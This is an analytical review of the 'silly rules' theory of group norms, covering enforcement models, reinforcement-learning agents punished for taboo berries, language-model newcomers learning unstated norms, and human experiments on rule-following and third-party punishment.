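Each person chooses how far to go in some activity, such as tax evasion, and then meets a random partner. People differ in how far they would like to go. They do worse when their partner's behaviour differs from their own, and everyone suffers when others go further. A law sets a maximum, and anyone caught above it pays a fine and has to come down to the limit. A law-abiding person therefore gains by reporting a partner who exceeds it. But people who break the law themselves can't report anyone, because the authorities might then investigate them too.

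If a law is much stricter than common practice, many people break it. Fewer people can then report violations, so breaking the law becomes safer and more people do it. Acemoglu and Jackson add a second activity with its own law and a separate partner. Neither activity affects what a person gains from the other, but someone who breaks either law can't report violations of either one. If the second law is very strict, more people therefore break the first. Acemoglu and Jackson suggest that harsh laws against minor drug offences could make laws against theft or gangs ineffective in this way.

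The silly-rules model assumes that adding a silly rule has no effect on who is willing to punish. That could change under Acemoglu and Jackson's mechanism, in which people who break a rule can't accuse others. Suppose that 60% of a group would punish theft, and the group introduces a dress code that half of those people refuse to follow. If breaking it disqualified them from accusing anyone else, only 30% could still punish a thief, and the group would no longer be worth belonging to. Adding silly rules would then reduce enforcement as well as mislead members about it.

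The same proposition also gives some support to silly rules. If the second law is about as strict as the first, fewer people break the first law than if there were no second law. Someone who obeys both keeps the option of reporting her partner in either activity, which gives her another reason to obey. A dress code that nearly everyone accepts might strengthen a group in the same way, whether or not it provides any information.

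This result may not carry over to silly rules. Both laws in the model restrict behaviour that harms other people, so neither is silly, although the mechanism depends on how many people break a law, not on whether the law protects anyone. A group without police also has no authorities to investigate an accuser. If she breaks the dress code and reports a theft, other members might dismiss her as a hypocrite, or they might see no connection between her clothes and the theft. Acemoglu and Jackson find that, when the fine is small, a person who has broken the law slightly may still report someone who has broken it badly. Similarly, people who break the dress code could still help to punish thieves if the penalty for going bareheaded is a little mockery.

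People are also more likely to follow a new rule if it is introduced gradually. Acemoglu and Jackson prove that, under certain conditions, everyone at first breaks a strict new law that arrives suddenly, but small steps towards the same law can lead to full compliance. Older people are used to the old standard and won't report younger people for behaviour close to their own, but each step moves the standard for the next generation. A silly rule that grows out of custom starts close to what people already do, so it should cause less trouble than one a ruler suddenly imposes.

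Another of their results supports the objection about selective punishment. If reporting a violation is a burden, people don't report small ones, because they have too little to gain. A group then tolerates minor offences that its laws forbid, even though the same people would report serious ones. If silly rules work like this, a bystander who ignores a bare head may still be willing to punish a thief.

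### Why a group would have silly rules at all

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that all human societies are likely to develop silly rules, but groups in their model cannot adopt or drop rules. Each simulated group has a fixed density of silly rules from the start.

The benefit of silly rules would at least have to exceed their burden over time. For a member with a shaken belief who watches a sound group for five timesteps before deciding, a density of 0.9 adds 0.16 to the expected total, before signalling costs. If she is a punisher, the silly rules also make her send nine extra signals per timestep, in calm periods as well as after shocks. At a signalling cost of 0.0005, these add up to 0.0045 per timestep, so silly rules would be worth having if unfounded shocks came more often than about once every 35 timesteps. At a signalling cost of 0.02, the extra signals add up to 0.18 per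 timestep. That exceeds the gain of 0.16, so silly rules would leave her worse off even if there were a shock in every timestep. This rough calculation ignores discounting between shocks and the value of leaving a bad group sooner.

Showing that silly rules benefit a group wouldn't explain how the rules arose. Members might choose them deliberately, though people who follow a food taboo seldom say they do it to find out whether their group enforces its rules. Alternatively, groups with many silly rules might outlast the others, and new groups might copy the survivors. Silly rules could then spread without anyone understanding their benefit, if shocks destroyed groups often enough and groups kept their rules long enough.

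Silly rules could also arise with no informational benefit. Wynn and colleagues, citing earlier work by Henrich and Boyd, note that group enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule. If people punish whoever departs from a practice, each person does best to follow it, whatever it is. *Normative Feeling* (2024) reports something similar in a simulation of agents that could punish one another for how they ate. Within each run, the agents' eating behaviour became more alike, but the behaviour they settled on varied between runs about ten times as much as when agents only competed with one another. Punishment was enough to produce a partly arbitrary standard, and the agents did not need to learn anything about how reliably others enforced it.

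The two explanations are compatible. Punishment could preserve an arbitrary rule that had appeared by chance, and the information from that punishment could then help groups with many such rules outlast groups with few. A model would need groups that can grow, split or imitate one another to test the second step. Groups in the silly-rules simulations can only shrink, so a group that survives a shock never passes its rules on.

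## Experiments with artificial agents

Members of the simulated groups know from the start how to punish and which acts to punish. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained agents that had to learn both by trial and error. The study, first released as a preprint in 2020, was the first to test silly rules with learning agents, and Gillian Hadfield was again a co-author.

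### A slow poison

In each episode, eight agents move around a small two-dimensional world for 1,000 steps and eat berries of 24 colours. A berry is normally worth 4 points. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, when every berry the agent eats starts to be worth only 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it can't easily learn that the pink one caused the drop.

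An agent can also fire a beam at another agent nearby. The agent that fires loses 20 points, and the agent it hits loses 35. An agent that eats a taboo berry is marked by a change of colour that the other agents can see but it cannot. Any agent that hits a marked agent receives 35 points, and the mark disappears.

| Target of the beam | Agent that fires | Agent it hits | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
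| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

Köster and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, no berry was taboo, so agents never gained points by firing the beam. In the second, the pink berry was taboo. In the third, a harmless berry was also taboo, and eating it brought the same mark and penalty. Each population had 12 agents, which trained under only one condition and took turns playing in groups of eight. Every agent had its own neural network, which started with random settings that training gradually adjusted to earn the agent more points.

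Punishment helps the agents learn about the poison because it comes soon after they eat the berry. The agents discount future points by 1% per step. Suppose an agent eats a berry every ten steps. The poison will eventually take 3 points from each berry, but when the agent eats, the total future loss is equivalent to only about 11 points. The loss from a punishment beam that hits a few steps later is equivalent to nearly 35.

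Köster and colleagues call the taboo on pink berries an important rule, but the poison hurts only the agent that eats it, so both taboos are silly rules by the 2018 definition. Breaking either taboo harms no other agent, so all punishment comes from third parties.

### What the second taboo changed

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous pink berries. With a taboo on those berries they did, and the group's total reward ended up higher even after subtracting the points lost to punishment. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, reduced poisoning further but raised total reward only in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations with one taboo and 15 with two. The populations with two taboos earned more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, although the difference in the sixth was no longer significant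 after correcting for ten comparisons.

In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, a draft of the same article, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) suggest two reasons why the advantage did not last. First, a rule with no material function remains a burden after the agents have learned what they can from it. For example, each correct punishment lowers the group's total by 20 points, the value of five healthy berries. Second, the agents may have avoided poison in clumsy ways, such as moving more slowly in general.

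The order in which the agents learned explains the temporary advantage. They first stopped firing at unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only then ate fewer taboo berries. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever berry the offender ate, but agents have to learn to avoid each colour separately. A second taboo therefore gives the group more offenders to practise on. Once the agents punish quickly and reliably, each can learn sooner which berries to avoid. Late in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one, even though twice as many of the berries around them were taboo.

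Since the conditions differed only in their taboos, the experiment is good evidence that the second taboo caused the improvement. The evidence that it did so by giving the agents practice is less conclusive. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). Among populations with two taboos, the correlation was only −0.39, which could easily be due to chance. A possible reason, given in the 2021 draft, is that all the populations with two taboos punished a lot, so there was little variation to compare.

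Köster and colleagues also tested agents one at a time, putting a copy of each in a room with only a berry or a marked agent. They switched off the copy's learning and gave it 30 steps. Agents that had trained with two taboos hit the marked agent sooner and avoided the pink berry more. The difference therefore came from what each agent had learned and did not depend on having well-behaved companions.

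The experiment has no condition in which the second taboo is also useful, such as a taboo on a second poisonous berry. That would presumably give the agents just as much practice in punishing and also help them avoid more poison. The agents benefit from having more violations to punish, and the only advantage of a silly rule is that these violations do no harm. In the 2021 draft, Köster and colleagues answer that a group can't add a useful rule without knowing what causes the harm, but can make up silly rules whenever it needs them.

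All these results come from populations of 12 agents, eight of which play at a time. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that this is too few to represent a human society accurately. They assume that larger populations would learn in the same way, but leave this for others to test. The benefit might also depend on how crowded the world is. In a sparse world, few agents would be near enough to punish an offender, and in a crowded one, a single taboo might give the agents enough practice.

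### What changed between the preprint and the article

The article attributes the benefit to practice in punishing and adds the tests of single agents. Its abstract is also less cautious than the preprint's, which limits the better outcomes to the middle stages of learning. The article's abstract reports higher overall returns without this limit, which appears only in the article's detailed results. The article also omits a sentence from the 2021 draft that describes the burdens of the extra taboo as "a strong counterweight to the usefulness of silly rules in the real world."

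### Learning how to punish and judging who will

In the 2021 draft, Köster and colleagues distinguish their study from the 2018 model. Group members in the 2018 model estimate whether enough people are willing to punish. The berry-eating agents have the more basic problem of learning which of their actions lead to which rewards. They have no belief about an enforcement rate, and they can't leave if enforcement is poor. The study therefore gives a second reason why silly rules might help a group, but it doesn't test the 2018 explanation.

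The two benefits would also arise at different times. Practice is most useful to agents that cannot yet punish well, so a settled group would need it mainly to train children and newcomers. In the 2018 model, everyone can already punish, and silly rules are most useful when members lose confidence in one another's willingness to punish.

The agents punish because each correct hit earns them 15 points, almost as much as four berries. In the 2018 model, by contrast, being a punisher can only lower a member's payoff. When no berry was taboo and hitting others never earned points, the agents soon stopped hitting. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied a "hefty reward" for punishing and have not shown that punishment would evolve without it. They suggest, but did not test, that agents could also learn to punish anyone who fails to punish, if the environment marked such agents too.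 Bystanders would then have a reason to enforce a silly rule, which they lack in the 2018 model.

Agents in the experiment also cannot punish selectively, because an offender looks the same to others whether it has eaten the poisonous berry or the harmless one. Skill in punishing one offence therefore carries over completely to the other. This builds in the 2018 model's assumption that whoever enforces silly rules also enforces important ones.

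A direct test of the 2018 explanation would need agents that could leave for a fixed reward, groups that differed in their share of punishers, and rules that protected agents from one another. Experimenters could then check whether agents in groups with more silly rules made better decisions about leaving.

### Language models as newcomers

In the berry world, a change of colour shows every onlooker that someone has broken a rule, but newcomers to a real group have to work out the rules for themselves. Wynn and colleagues tested whether language models could do this.

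In an experiment by Wynn and colleagues, a newcomer joins two established agents to answer difficult multiple-choice questions over several rounds of discussion. The established agents follow a norm that nobody explains, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji in every message, beginning messages with the made-up word "gramblix" or writing "drendal" instead of "and". They share their reasoning, which helps the newcomer answer correctly, only if its last message followed the norm. The experiment used 48 such norms, most of them unlikely to appear in a model's training data. The newcomer mostly watches at first, then takes part more often over the course of 50 questions.

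A newcomer that had only a memory of its last ten debates failed to learn the norms. Its accuracy stayed below 0.3, well short of what it achieved when the others shared their reasoning unconditionally. Using a stronger model, Claude Sonnet, did not solve the problem. The instructions may partly explain this, because they told the newcomer to find a way back into the discussion if the others were unwilling to engage but did not mention a possible norm.

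Wynn and colleagues then added a component that rewrote the newcomer's messages based on earlier conversations. They tried four designs and three language models. With the best model, Gemma 4 31B, the messages followed the norm about 69% of the time on average, compared with about 35% for each of the other two. Some of the remaining failures probably come from poor execution, since a model may correctly identify a norm, such as using the word "true" exactly twice, and still miscount. Messages followed norms that required a small insertion, such as a symbol, 61% of the time, but norms that required an exact count only 17% of the time.

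### Habits that nobody enforces

In another experiment, Wynn and colleagues gave individual established agents harmless habits, such as using a particular word. The newcomer copied these habits even though no agent excluded it for not sharing them, and it copied the most habits under the settings where it best followed the real norm. In one case, where the norm was to include a lightning bolt in every message, the newcomer identified the norm correctly but concluded that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish".

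Copying everything can be sensible when it takes little effort. A newcomer that uses all four markers is sure to satisfy the norm, but one that drops them one at a time to see what happens may lose access to the discussion. In two of the designs, the newcomers paid particular attention to when the established agents refused to answer. These newcomers copied fewer habits but still could not reliably tell habits from the norm.

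Wynn and colleagues therefore limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, so that copying these habits left less room for anything else. A newcomer that understood what the others enforced would have skipped the sonnet and kept the lightning bolt. Instead, newcomers' accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply in nearly every setting, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B. Preschool children did better at a similar task in a 2016 experiment that Wynn and colleagues cite, copying fewer pointless actions when copying had a downside.

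Sonnets and long checklists may also have made the norm harder to spot, so copying may not explain the whole decline. But the decline was especially steep in the settings where newcomers had copied the most habits before, as one would expect if they were still wasting words on those habits.

An agent that can't tell enforced rules from habits can't use silly rules to judge enforcement. In the 2018 model, a member lowers her estimate of enforcement when a bystander lets a violation pass, which makes sense only if a rule was actually broken. Suppose an agent believes that all four markers are compulsory, when only the lightning bolt is. If people leave out each marker equally often, the agent will see a refusal after only one omission in four, and will put the enforcement rate at 25% in a group where everyone enforces the only rule. Longer observation will make it more confident of the wrong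 figure.

A newcomer cannot learn what is compulsory just by watching others comply, since a rule that everyone follows looks like a shared habit. In the experiments by Wynn and colleagues, the established agents always followed the norm, so the newcomer could see a penalty only by incurring one. *NormGym* (2026) describes a grid world in which a newcomer can also watch other agents break a hidden norm and receive public sanctions. This is closer to the silly-rules model, where members learn from how bystanders treat other people.

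### Two errors that the 2018 paper predicted

An AI system that recognised every enforced rule would still need to identify which ones protect people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that systems that didn't do this would make two errors.

One error is to expect silly and important rules to vary equally from place to place. An important rule usually has a function, so it tends to change only when there is a reason, but a silly rule such as a dress code can change arbitrarily. Suppose a system has learned in one town that people cover their heads and that drivers slow down near schools. The next town actually has a 20% chance of sharing the dress code and a 90% chance of sharing the driving rule. A system that treated the rules alike might put both chances at 55%, which is too high for the dress code and too low for the driving rule.

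The other error is to treat every enforced rule as equally important. This does no harm while a system can follow all the rules, but if it can't, it will cut back on all of them equally. A delivery robot that is running late might save time by skipping a customary greeting at each door or by speeding past a school. It should skip the greeting, but it has no reason to prefer that if it has learned only that people object to both.

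The berry-eating agents would probably make the second error. They are punished equally for eating either taboo berry and never learned to recognise the poison from its own effects, so if they had to eat one of the two, they would have little reason to choose the harmless one. The word limit in Wynn and colleagues' experiment creates a similar shortage, but the experiment tests whether a newcomer can put an enforced norm ahead of a habit. It includes no important rules, so it does not show whether a language model would put them ahead of silly ones.

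A system that tries to distinguish silly rules from important ones may get it wrong. Köster and colleagues give the example of maize, which people in many cultures soak in an alkaline solution before eating. Skipping this step damages health in the long run, but the people who follow the practice often don't know why it helps. A system that had data only on the extra work might classify the practice as a silly rule and drop it when time was short.

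### Machines that ignore silly rules

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also asked what would happen if many machines, such as self-driving cars among human drivers, joined a human group but did not help enforce its silly rules. They wondered whether this would have the same effect as lowering the density of silly rules, since people would learn less from watching bystanders.

Adding machines that ignore silly rules would have the same effect as lowering the density of silly rules only if people could tell which bystanders were machines. Suppose that 20% of bystanders are such machines, and that 60% of the humans punish violations. An observer who can't tell them apart will see punishment from 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of bystanders. As she makes more observations, her estimate will approach 48%, which is below the one-half that makes membership worthwhile. A lower density of silly rules would give her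 fewer observations, but her estimate would still approach 60% as they accumulated.

Whether this misleads her about her own safety depends on whether the machines enforce important rules. If they ignore those too, and are just as likely to be the bystander when she is at risk, her chance of protection is also 48%, and she is right to leave. But designers might well build machines that ignore dress codes but always report theft. Her chance of protection would then be 0.48 + 0.20 = 68%, so the machines would have made the group safer even though it looks less safe to her.

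The table shows this second case for a member with a shaken belief (counts of 1.2:0.8), who decides after five timesteps at a density of 0.9. She judges each bystander by how that bystander treats the rule that applies, as in the earlier example of selective punishment.

| Bystanders | Probability that she wrongly leaves |
|---|---|
| All human | 0.06 |
| 20% machines, which she recognises and ignores | 0.07 |
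| 20% machines, which she mistakes for people | 0.44 |

A person who doesn't recognise the machines leaves a good group almost half the time, but if she recognises them, she loses only a fifth of her observations, which makes little difference when she has fifty. Drivers can often recognise a driverless car, but people in an online discussion may not know that a silent participant is a machine.

One solution would be to have machines enforce silly rules too. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue for AI agents that choose behaviour like that of people in a democracy. They use the term "normative competence" for the ability to detect sanctions, connect them with particular acts and adjust future behaviour. They also want AI systems to help enforce rules, which the 2018 paper left as an open question.

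But machines that enforce silly rules can also mislead people in the opposite direction, because a machine that punishes as programmed provides no evidence that the people around it would do the same. Suppose 80% of bystanders are humans, 40% of whom punish violations, and the other 20% are machines that punish every breach of a silly rule. An observer sees 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 52% of bystanders punish and concludes that the group enforces its important rules. If the machines do nothing about theft, her chance of protection from it is only 32%. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised the related question of whether enforcement by robots might change the meaning of silly rules and make them less useful as signals.

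## Evidence from human groups and rival explanations

A machine that enforces dress codes can mislead people only if they treat that enforcement as evidence of whether a group enforces its important rules. No experiment with human participants seems to have tested whether they do. A direct test would vary how often silly rules apply in a group, then measure how well members think the important rules are enforced and whether they choose to stay.

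In the earlier example of a sound group after a belief shock, about 32% of members wrongly leave after meeting five people, and about 6% after meeting fifty. If real people behaved like this, this test would need only about 35 participants in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experimenter should vary how often silly rules apply, not how many there are, because density depends on how often they apply. A single dress code that people encounter all day can produce the same density as a dozen rules that seldom apply.

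The existing evidence is indirect. Most of it concerns whether people keep arbitrary rules, and only a little concerns whether they enforce them.

### Waiting at a red light

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, measured how willing people are to follow a pointless rule. Each participant started with €8 and moved a stick figure past five red traffic lights on a screen, losing €0.08 per second. The stated rule was to wait at each light until it turned green, but there was no penalty for walking on. Participants who ignored the lights could finish with about €6, compared with about €4 for those who waited at all five. Waiting helped nobody else, so the rule was silly by the 2018 definition. According to Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, 62.5% of the participants followed it.

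Some of the participants then played a game in groups of four. In each of ten periods, every player received 50 tokens and chose how many to put into a group account. Each token in the account paid half a token to every member, so contributing a token doubled its value to the group but left the contributor half a token worse off. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov had secretly divided each set of eight participants into two groups, with the four who had waited longest at the lights in one and the other four in the second. Contributions held up in the nine groups of rule-followers but soon fell in the nine groups of rule-breakers.

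When the experimenters formed groups without sorting, a person's waiting time did not predict how much she contributed. Their explanation is that rule-followers obey a norm of contributing as long as others do, so a rule-follower among rule-breakers soon stops contributing too. This partly supports the silly-rules model, in which a member needs to know about the group as a whole more than about any one person. Groups that differed in their share of rule-followers also differed in whether cooperation lasted.

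But the sorting created an extreme contrast. If five in eight people follow the rule, the top four in a typical set of eight are all followers, and the bottom four include only one. Groups that form in other ways may differ much less. The participants also didn't know how their partners had behaved at the lights. The experiment therefore shows that behaviour under a silly rule can reveal something useful about a group, but not that members would notice it and draw the right conclusion.

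Following a rule is also different from enforcing it, since a person may wait at every red light and never confront anyone who doesn't. The closest these experiments come to testing enforcement is a game in which one person proposes how to divide €16 and the other sets the lowest offer she will accept. If the offer is below her minimum, both get nothing. Among the 138 players, those who had waited longer at the lights set higher minimums, so they were more willing to give up money to punish a stingy proposer. This connects following a silly rule with punishing unfairness, but the players were punishing unfair offers made to themselves, and the silly-rules model depends on people who would punish on someone else's behalf.

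Some evidence suggests that the tendency to keep arbitrary rules is a lasting trait. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2018), in *A portable method of eliciting respect for social norms*, used a more abstract task and found similar choices in five countries. Gächter and colleagues describe an experiment in which the same people did a task of this kind twice, a month apart. About 61% followed the rule the first time and 62% the second, and individuals' tendencies were stable. The silly-rules model also assumes stable types, but they differ in whether they punish violations rather than in whether they follow rules.

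### How much compliance needs no enforcement

Gächter and colleagues simplified the traffic-light task and ran several versions of it with 14,034 participants, most of them online. In the basic version, each participant was anonymous and alone, and started with 20 units of money but lost one every second. Overall, 65.6% waited for the green light, although they gave up about half of their possible earnings by doing so. The share was 57.8% among those who first answered questions about how the payments worked. When the experimenters replaced the traffic light with a grey area and a cross, to remove any association with road safety, 59.7% still followed the rule.

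Obedience on this scale makes compliance weak evidence of enforcement, as in the earlier example of people who obey from habit. If 60% of people would keep a silly rule with nobody watching, members judging enforcement from compliance alone would need about four times as many observations as if everyone obeyed only from fear. They would learn more by watching what happens when someone breaks the rule.

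Seeing others break a rule can also lead people to break it themselves, an effect the silly-rules model leaves out. In one experiment, participants did the task while watching the recorded moves of one to six earlier participants. Without these recordings, 77% waited, but only 55% waited when they saw six people all break the rule. When participants watched two or more people, a single violator among them lowered the share who waited by about eight percentage points. Seeing everyone keep the rule made almost no difference, perhaps because few people remained to be persuaded. In a related experiment, about a third of participants refused to wait however many others waited.

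The effect of seeing violations also lasted. When participants later did the task alone, those who had seen all their companions break the rule were about 12 percentage points more likely to break it than those who had seen none do so. In the model, an unpunished breach of a silly rule gives onlookers information and does no damage. If breaches encourage imitation, silly rules aren't a completely safe way to test enforcement. The damage would be small if people copied only the breach, but serious if they also began to break important rules.

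Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008) reported that signs of rule-breaking can lead people to break other rules. In field experiments in the Dutch city of Groningen, passers-by were more likely to drop litter where there was graffiti. They were also more likely to steal an envelope with money visible inside if the letter box had graffiti on it or litter around it. Wicherts and Bakker (2014) later questioned the methods and statistics behind this research. Even if the effect is real, the experiments did not directly test the silly-rules model. The rules against graffiti and litter are important, because both spoil a place for other people, and the experimenters measured how often people broke rules, not how often they punished others.

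Gächter and colleagues also compared a silly rule with an important one. They set aside a dollar for the Red Cross and cancelled the donation if the participant broke the rule, so waiting now benefited someone else. Compliance rose only from 55% to 61%. Adding a 10% chance of losing all the money from the task made almost no further difference, while a 90% chance raised compliance to 78%.

| Version of the task | Share who followed the rule |
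|---|---|
| Violation harms nobody | 55% |
| Violation cancels a donation | 61% |
| Violation cancels a donation, 10% chance of punishment | 62% |
| Violation cancels a donation, 90% chance of punishment | 78% |

Each participant saw only one version, so the experiment doesn't show whether the people who keep silly rules also keep important ones. A group could obey both kinds at similar rates even if a person's behaviour under one didn't predict her behaviour under the other. A computer also did all the punishing, so nobody had to decide whether a breach deserved it.

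### Punishing one thing under the name of another

Bystanders may enforce a silly rule because they object to something else the offender did. In *Doesn't everybody jaywalk?*, Wylie and Gantman (2023) studied what they call phantom rules, which are formally in force but which people often break and rarely enforce. Their American examples include the rules against jaywalking and downloading music without paying.

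In the first experiment, 409 participants acted as observers of a sharing game. An "allocator" divided five points with a "receiver" in each of five rounds. Both were computer programs, though the participants believed they were people. One rule banned offers that included a fraction of a point, but the instructions added that earlier observers had let such offers pass. The allocator always broke this rule once. The observer then had to declare the whole game valid or invalid. If she declared it valid, everyone's payout tripled. If she declared it invalid, the allocator got nothing and the observer gave up her own chance of a larger payout.

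The selfish allocator kept an average of 3.9 of the five points, and the generous one kept 1.3. Both committed the same offence, and no rule forbade selfishness, yet participants were more likely to invalidate the game when the allocator was selfish. The odds that they would let the game stand were 0.58 times as high for the selfish allocator as for the generous one. For example, if 60% of participants would let the game stand with a generous allocator, about 47% would do so with a selfish one.

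Punishers in the silly-rules model treat all offenders alike, and an onlooker who relied on that assumption could badly misjudge a group. Suppose that 80% of a group would punish any thief, but these punishers enforce the dress code only against people they already dislike, who are a quarter of those who break it. An onlooker would see punishment after only 20% of dress-code breaches and conclude that the group was not worth belonging to, although it protects its members well.

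She could learn more if she knew the offenders. If she saw an observer invoke the ban on fractions against a selfish allocator but not against a generous one, she would have good evidence that the observer objects to selfishness, which is useful to know because selfishness affects other people. But she would have to infer the observer's motive from what else each allocator had done, and in a large group she often wouldn't know this.

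Some motives for punishing don't give an onlooker this reassurance. Wylie and Gantman cite studies in which third parties punished differently depending on the offender's group membership or physical attractiveness. They also cite evidence that people want strangers punished for severe offences, but not their own friends and relatives. A member who watched a group enforce its dress code against outsiders could therefore overestimate how likely it is to punish a thief with many friends.

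Similarly, someone who lets a breach pass may think that punishing it is another person's job. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* gives the example of the Turkana, among whom a warrior's peers enforce bravery in battle. A member who counted everyone except the warrior's peers as someone who doesn't punish would underestimate enforcement.

The objection is strongest for rules that people often break. In later experiments on real laws, Wylie and Gantman found that Americans thought punishing someone for breaking a phantom rule was more justified if he had also violated a social norm. They did not find this difference for more typical laws. A food taboo that nearly everyone keeps may be closer to a typical law, so people may enforce it more evenly. However, when people break a taboo less often, there are fewer breaches to learn from.

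### Punishment in small and large communities

Considerable evidence supports the model's basic premise that people without police punish on behalf of others. Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, coded 3,961 ethnographic passages about 60 largely non-industrial societies. They estimate that third-party punishment occurred in 94% of the societies and direct retaliation by victims in 67%.

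The punishers were sometimes officials. In preliminary coding of 1,176 passages about punishment on behalf of the community, 38% described enforcement by an institution and 27% described enforcement without one. The rest were unclear or described both. Enforcement without an institution occurred among the Mbuti of the Congo Basin, for example, whose camps punished people with ridicule, ostracism and occasionally force. Only this kind of enforcement resembles the silly-rules model, in which the punishers are bystanders with no office or salary.

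How well the silly-rules model applies also depends on whom punishers defend. In 39% of societies with third-party punishment, some people punished on behalf of their relatives. Someone who acts only for her relatives has no reason to enforce a silly rule, because breaking it hurts nobody in her family. If she ignores a bare head, an onlooker learns nothing about whether she would avenge her brother. Silly rules should therefore be a poor guide to safety where members depend mainly on relatives for protection, and a better one where people punish on behalf of the whole community. Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues found that punishment on behalf of relatives tended to be more common in societies organised around kinship, though the estimate was uncertain.

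Larger societies might have more punishment of this kind. Marlowe and colleagues (2008) compared economic game results across a range of societies and found more third-party punishment in the larger ones. In the ethnographic data, the relationship depends on what else the analysis includes. When community size was considered alone, an increase of one standard deviation was associated with about 19% higher odds that a passage described punishment on behalf of the community, enough to raise the share of such passages from 25% to about 28%.

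Once Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues accounted for kinship, intensive production, and technological and social differentiation (specialised work and political integration), the association between community size and general punishment disappeared. On their scale, the estimate fell from 0.17 to −0.02, with a 90% credible interval from −0.17 to 0.15. The estimate for differentiation remained positive at 0.18, but its 90% interval just included zero. Larger communities may therefore have more general punishment mainly because they tend to have specialised roles and formal procedures, including courts and police.

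None of this tests the model's prediction about how well groups keep their members after a belief shock. Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues did not count silly rules or record whether people had lost confidence in one another. The passages they used reflect what ethnographers thought worth writing down, and a dramatic execution is more likely to appear in a book than daily teasing about clothes. If small penalties for silly rules are common but go unrecorded, they will look rarer in this kind of evidence than they are.

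In the traffic-light experiments, participants responded to the proportion of companions who broke the rule, and the number of violators had no separate effect. This fits the model, in which members also estimate a proportion. But the experiments are limited evidence of how people judge groups of different sizes, because the groups had at most six companions and participants were deciding whether to obey, not whether to leave.

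### Other reasons for having silly rules

Even if people did learn about enforcement from silly rules, groups might have those rules for other reasons. The main rival explanations make different predictions about which rules a group will have and when they will last:

| Explanation | What a silly rule does | Where its predictions differ |
|---|---|---|
| Silly-rules model | Gives members evidence about enforcement | Rules should apply often and be easy to enforce |
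| Test of commitment | Keeps out people who are not committed | Rules should be hard to follow, even if they seldom apply |
| Group marker | Distinguishes members from outsiders | Rules should differ most where groups meet |
| Tool of the powerful | Serves whoever makes or enforces the rules | Rules should burden the weak and change when power changes hands |
| Punishment alone | Nothing necessarily | Harmful rules should last as well as harmless ones |

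The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in 1992 that strict religious groups benefit from burdensome rules because these deter people who would enjoy the group's benefits without contributing. A rule that anyone could follow without effort would not deter them. In the silly-rules model, by contrast, any burden on punishers makes silly rules less worthwhile.

The traffic-light game is easier to explain as a test of commitment. Waiting at all five lights reduced a participant's earnings by a third, and this loss separated rule-followers from everyone else. If waiting had been free, nearly everyone might have waited, and the experimenters could not have told them apart. In a related paper, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov describe the task as a way to screen for people who cooperate when others do.

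Sosis and Bressler (2003) tested the commitment theory on 83 communes in nineteenth-century America. Religious communes that imposed more burdensome requirements tended to last longer, but secular ones did not. This supports the commitment theory only in part, and it doesn't rule out the silly-rules model. More requirements demand more sacrifice from members, but they probably also give members more chances to see one another enforce the rules. The difference between religious and secular communes is a problem for both theories, since neither sacrifice nor information obviously depends on religion. A defender of the silly-rules model could reply that secular members were more likely to consider a silly rule pointless, and so to ignore breaches of it.

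A better comparison would separate burden from frequency. One commune might require a severe initiation and little afterwards, while another might have light rules about greetings and seating that apply at every meal. The commitment theory predicts that the first commune would do better. The silly-rules model predicts that the second would, particularly if some event made members doubt one another years after they had joined. The two theories also differ on whose burden matters. A fast that is hard on the person fasting may take little effort to enforce, so a rule could be demanding enough to test commitment and still be as easy to enforce as the silly-rules model requires.

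Silly rules might instead mark who belongs to a group. A visible custom of dress or food helps people to recognise those who share their other norms, and it works best if neighbouring groups do something different. The silly-rules model does not depend on neighbours, so even an isolated group could benefit from a silly rule. Köster and colleagues mention both group markers and customs that survive as by-products of cultural learning. They object that a society would do better to keep few customs of either kind, since enforcing them takes effort and brings no material benefit. One or two markers should be enough to identify a member. But the 2018 model does not explain a large number of different rules either, because a group could reach a high density with one rule that applied all the time.

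Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017) argue that people design rules to serve their own interests, and that a group's rules reflect who has the power to impose them. On this view, a rule that seems pointless to an outsider may benefit some members of the group. For example, Hawaii's ban on men and women eating together would have served one sex's interests if it reserved better food or more influence for that sex. A rule that materially benefits a chief when others obey it is not silly by the 2018 definition, so the disagreement is partly about which rules count as silly. Their explanation also predicts that a rule will weaken when its beneficiaries lose power, which the silly-rules model gives no reason to expect.

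A silly rule may also survive without benefiting anyone, since punishment can stabilise almost any practice. Boyd and Richerson showed in 1992 that this holds even in a large group if people also punish those who fail to punish. Each person then does best by following the rule and enforcing it, even if everyone would be better off without it. This gives an individual bystander a reason to enforce the rule, which the silly-rules model does not provide. Finding many silly rules in a society is therefore not evidence that they are useful.

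The two explanations lead to different predictions about harmful rules. If punishment alone keeps rules in place, harmful rules should last about as long as harmless ones. If groups with informative rules outlast other groups, seriously harmful rules should be rarer, because a group could get the same information from less harmful ones. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* notes that some norms have harmful material consequences, and that communities have fought wars over minor differences in ritual. These examples show that harmful rules can survive, but a test would have to compare how often harmful and harmless rules do so.

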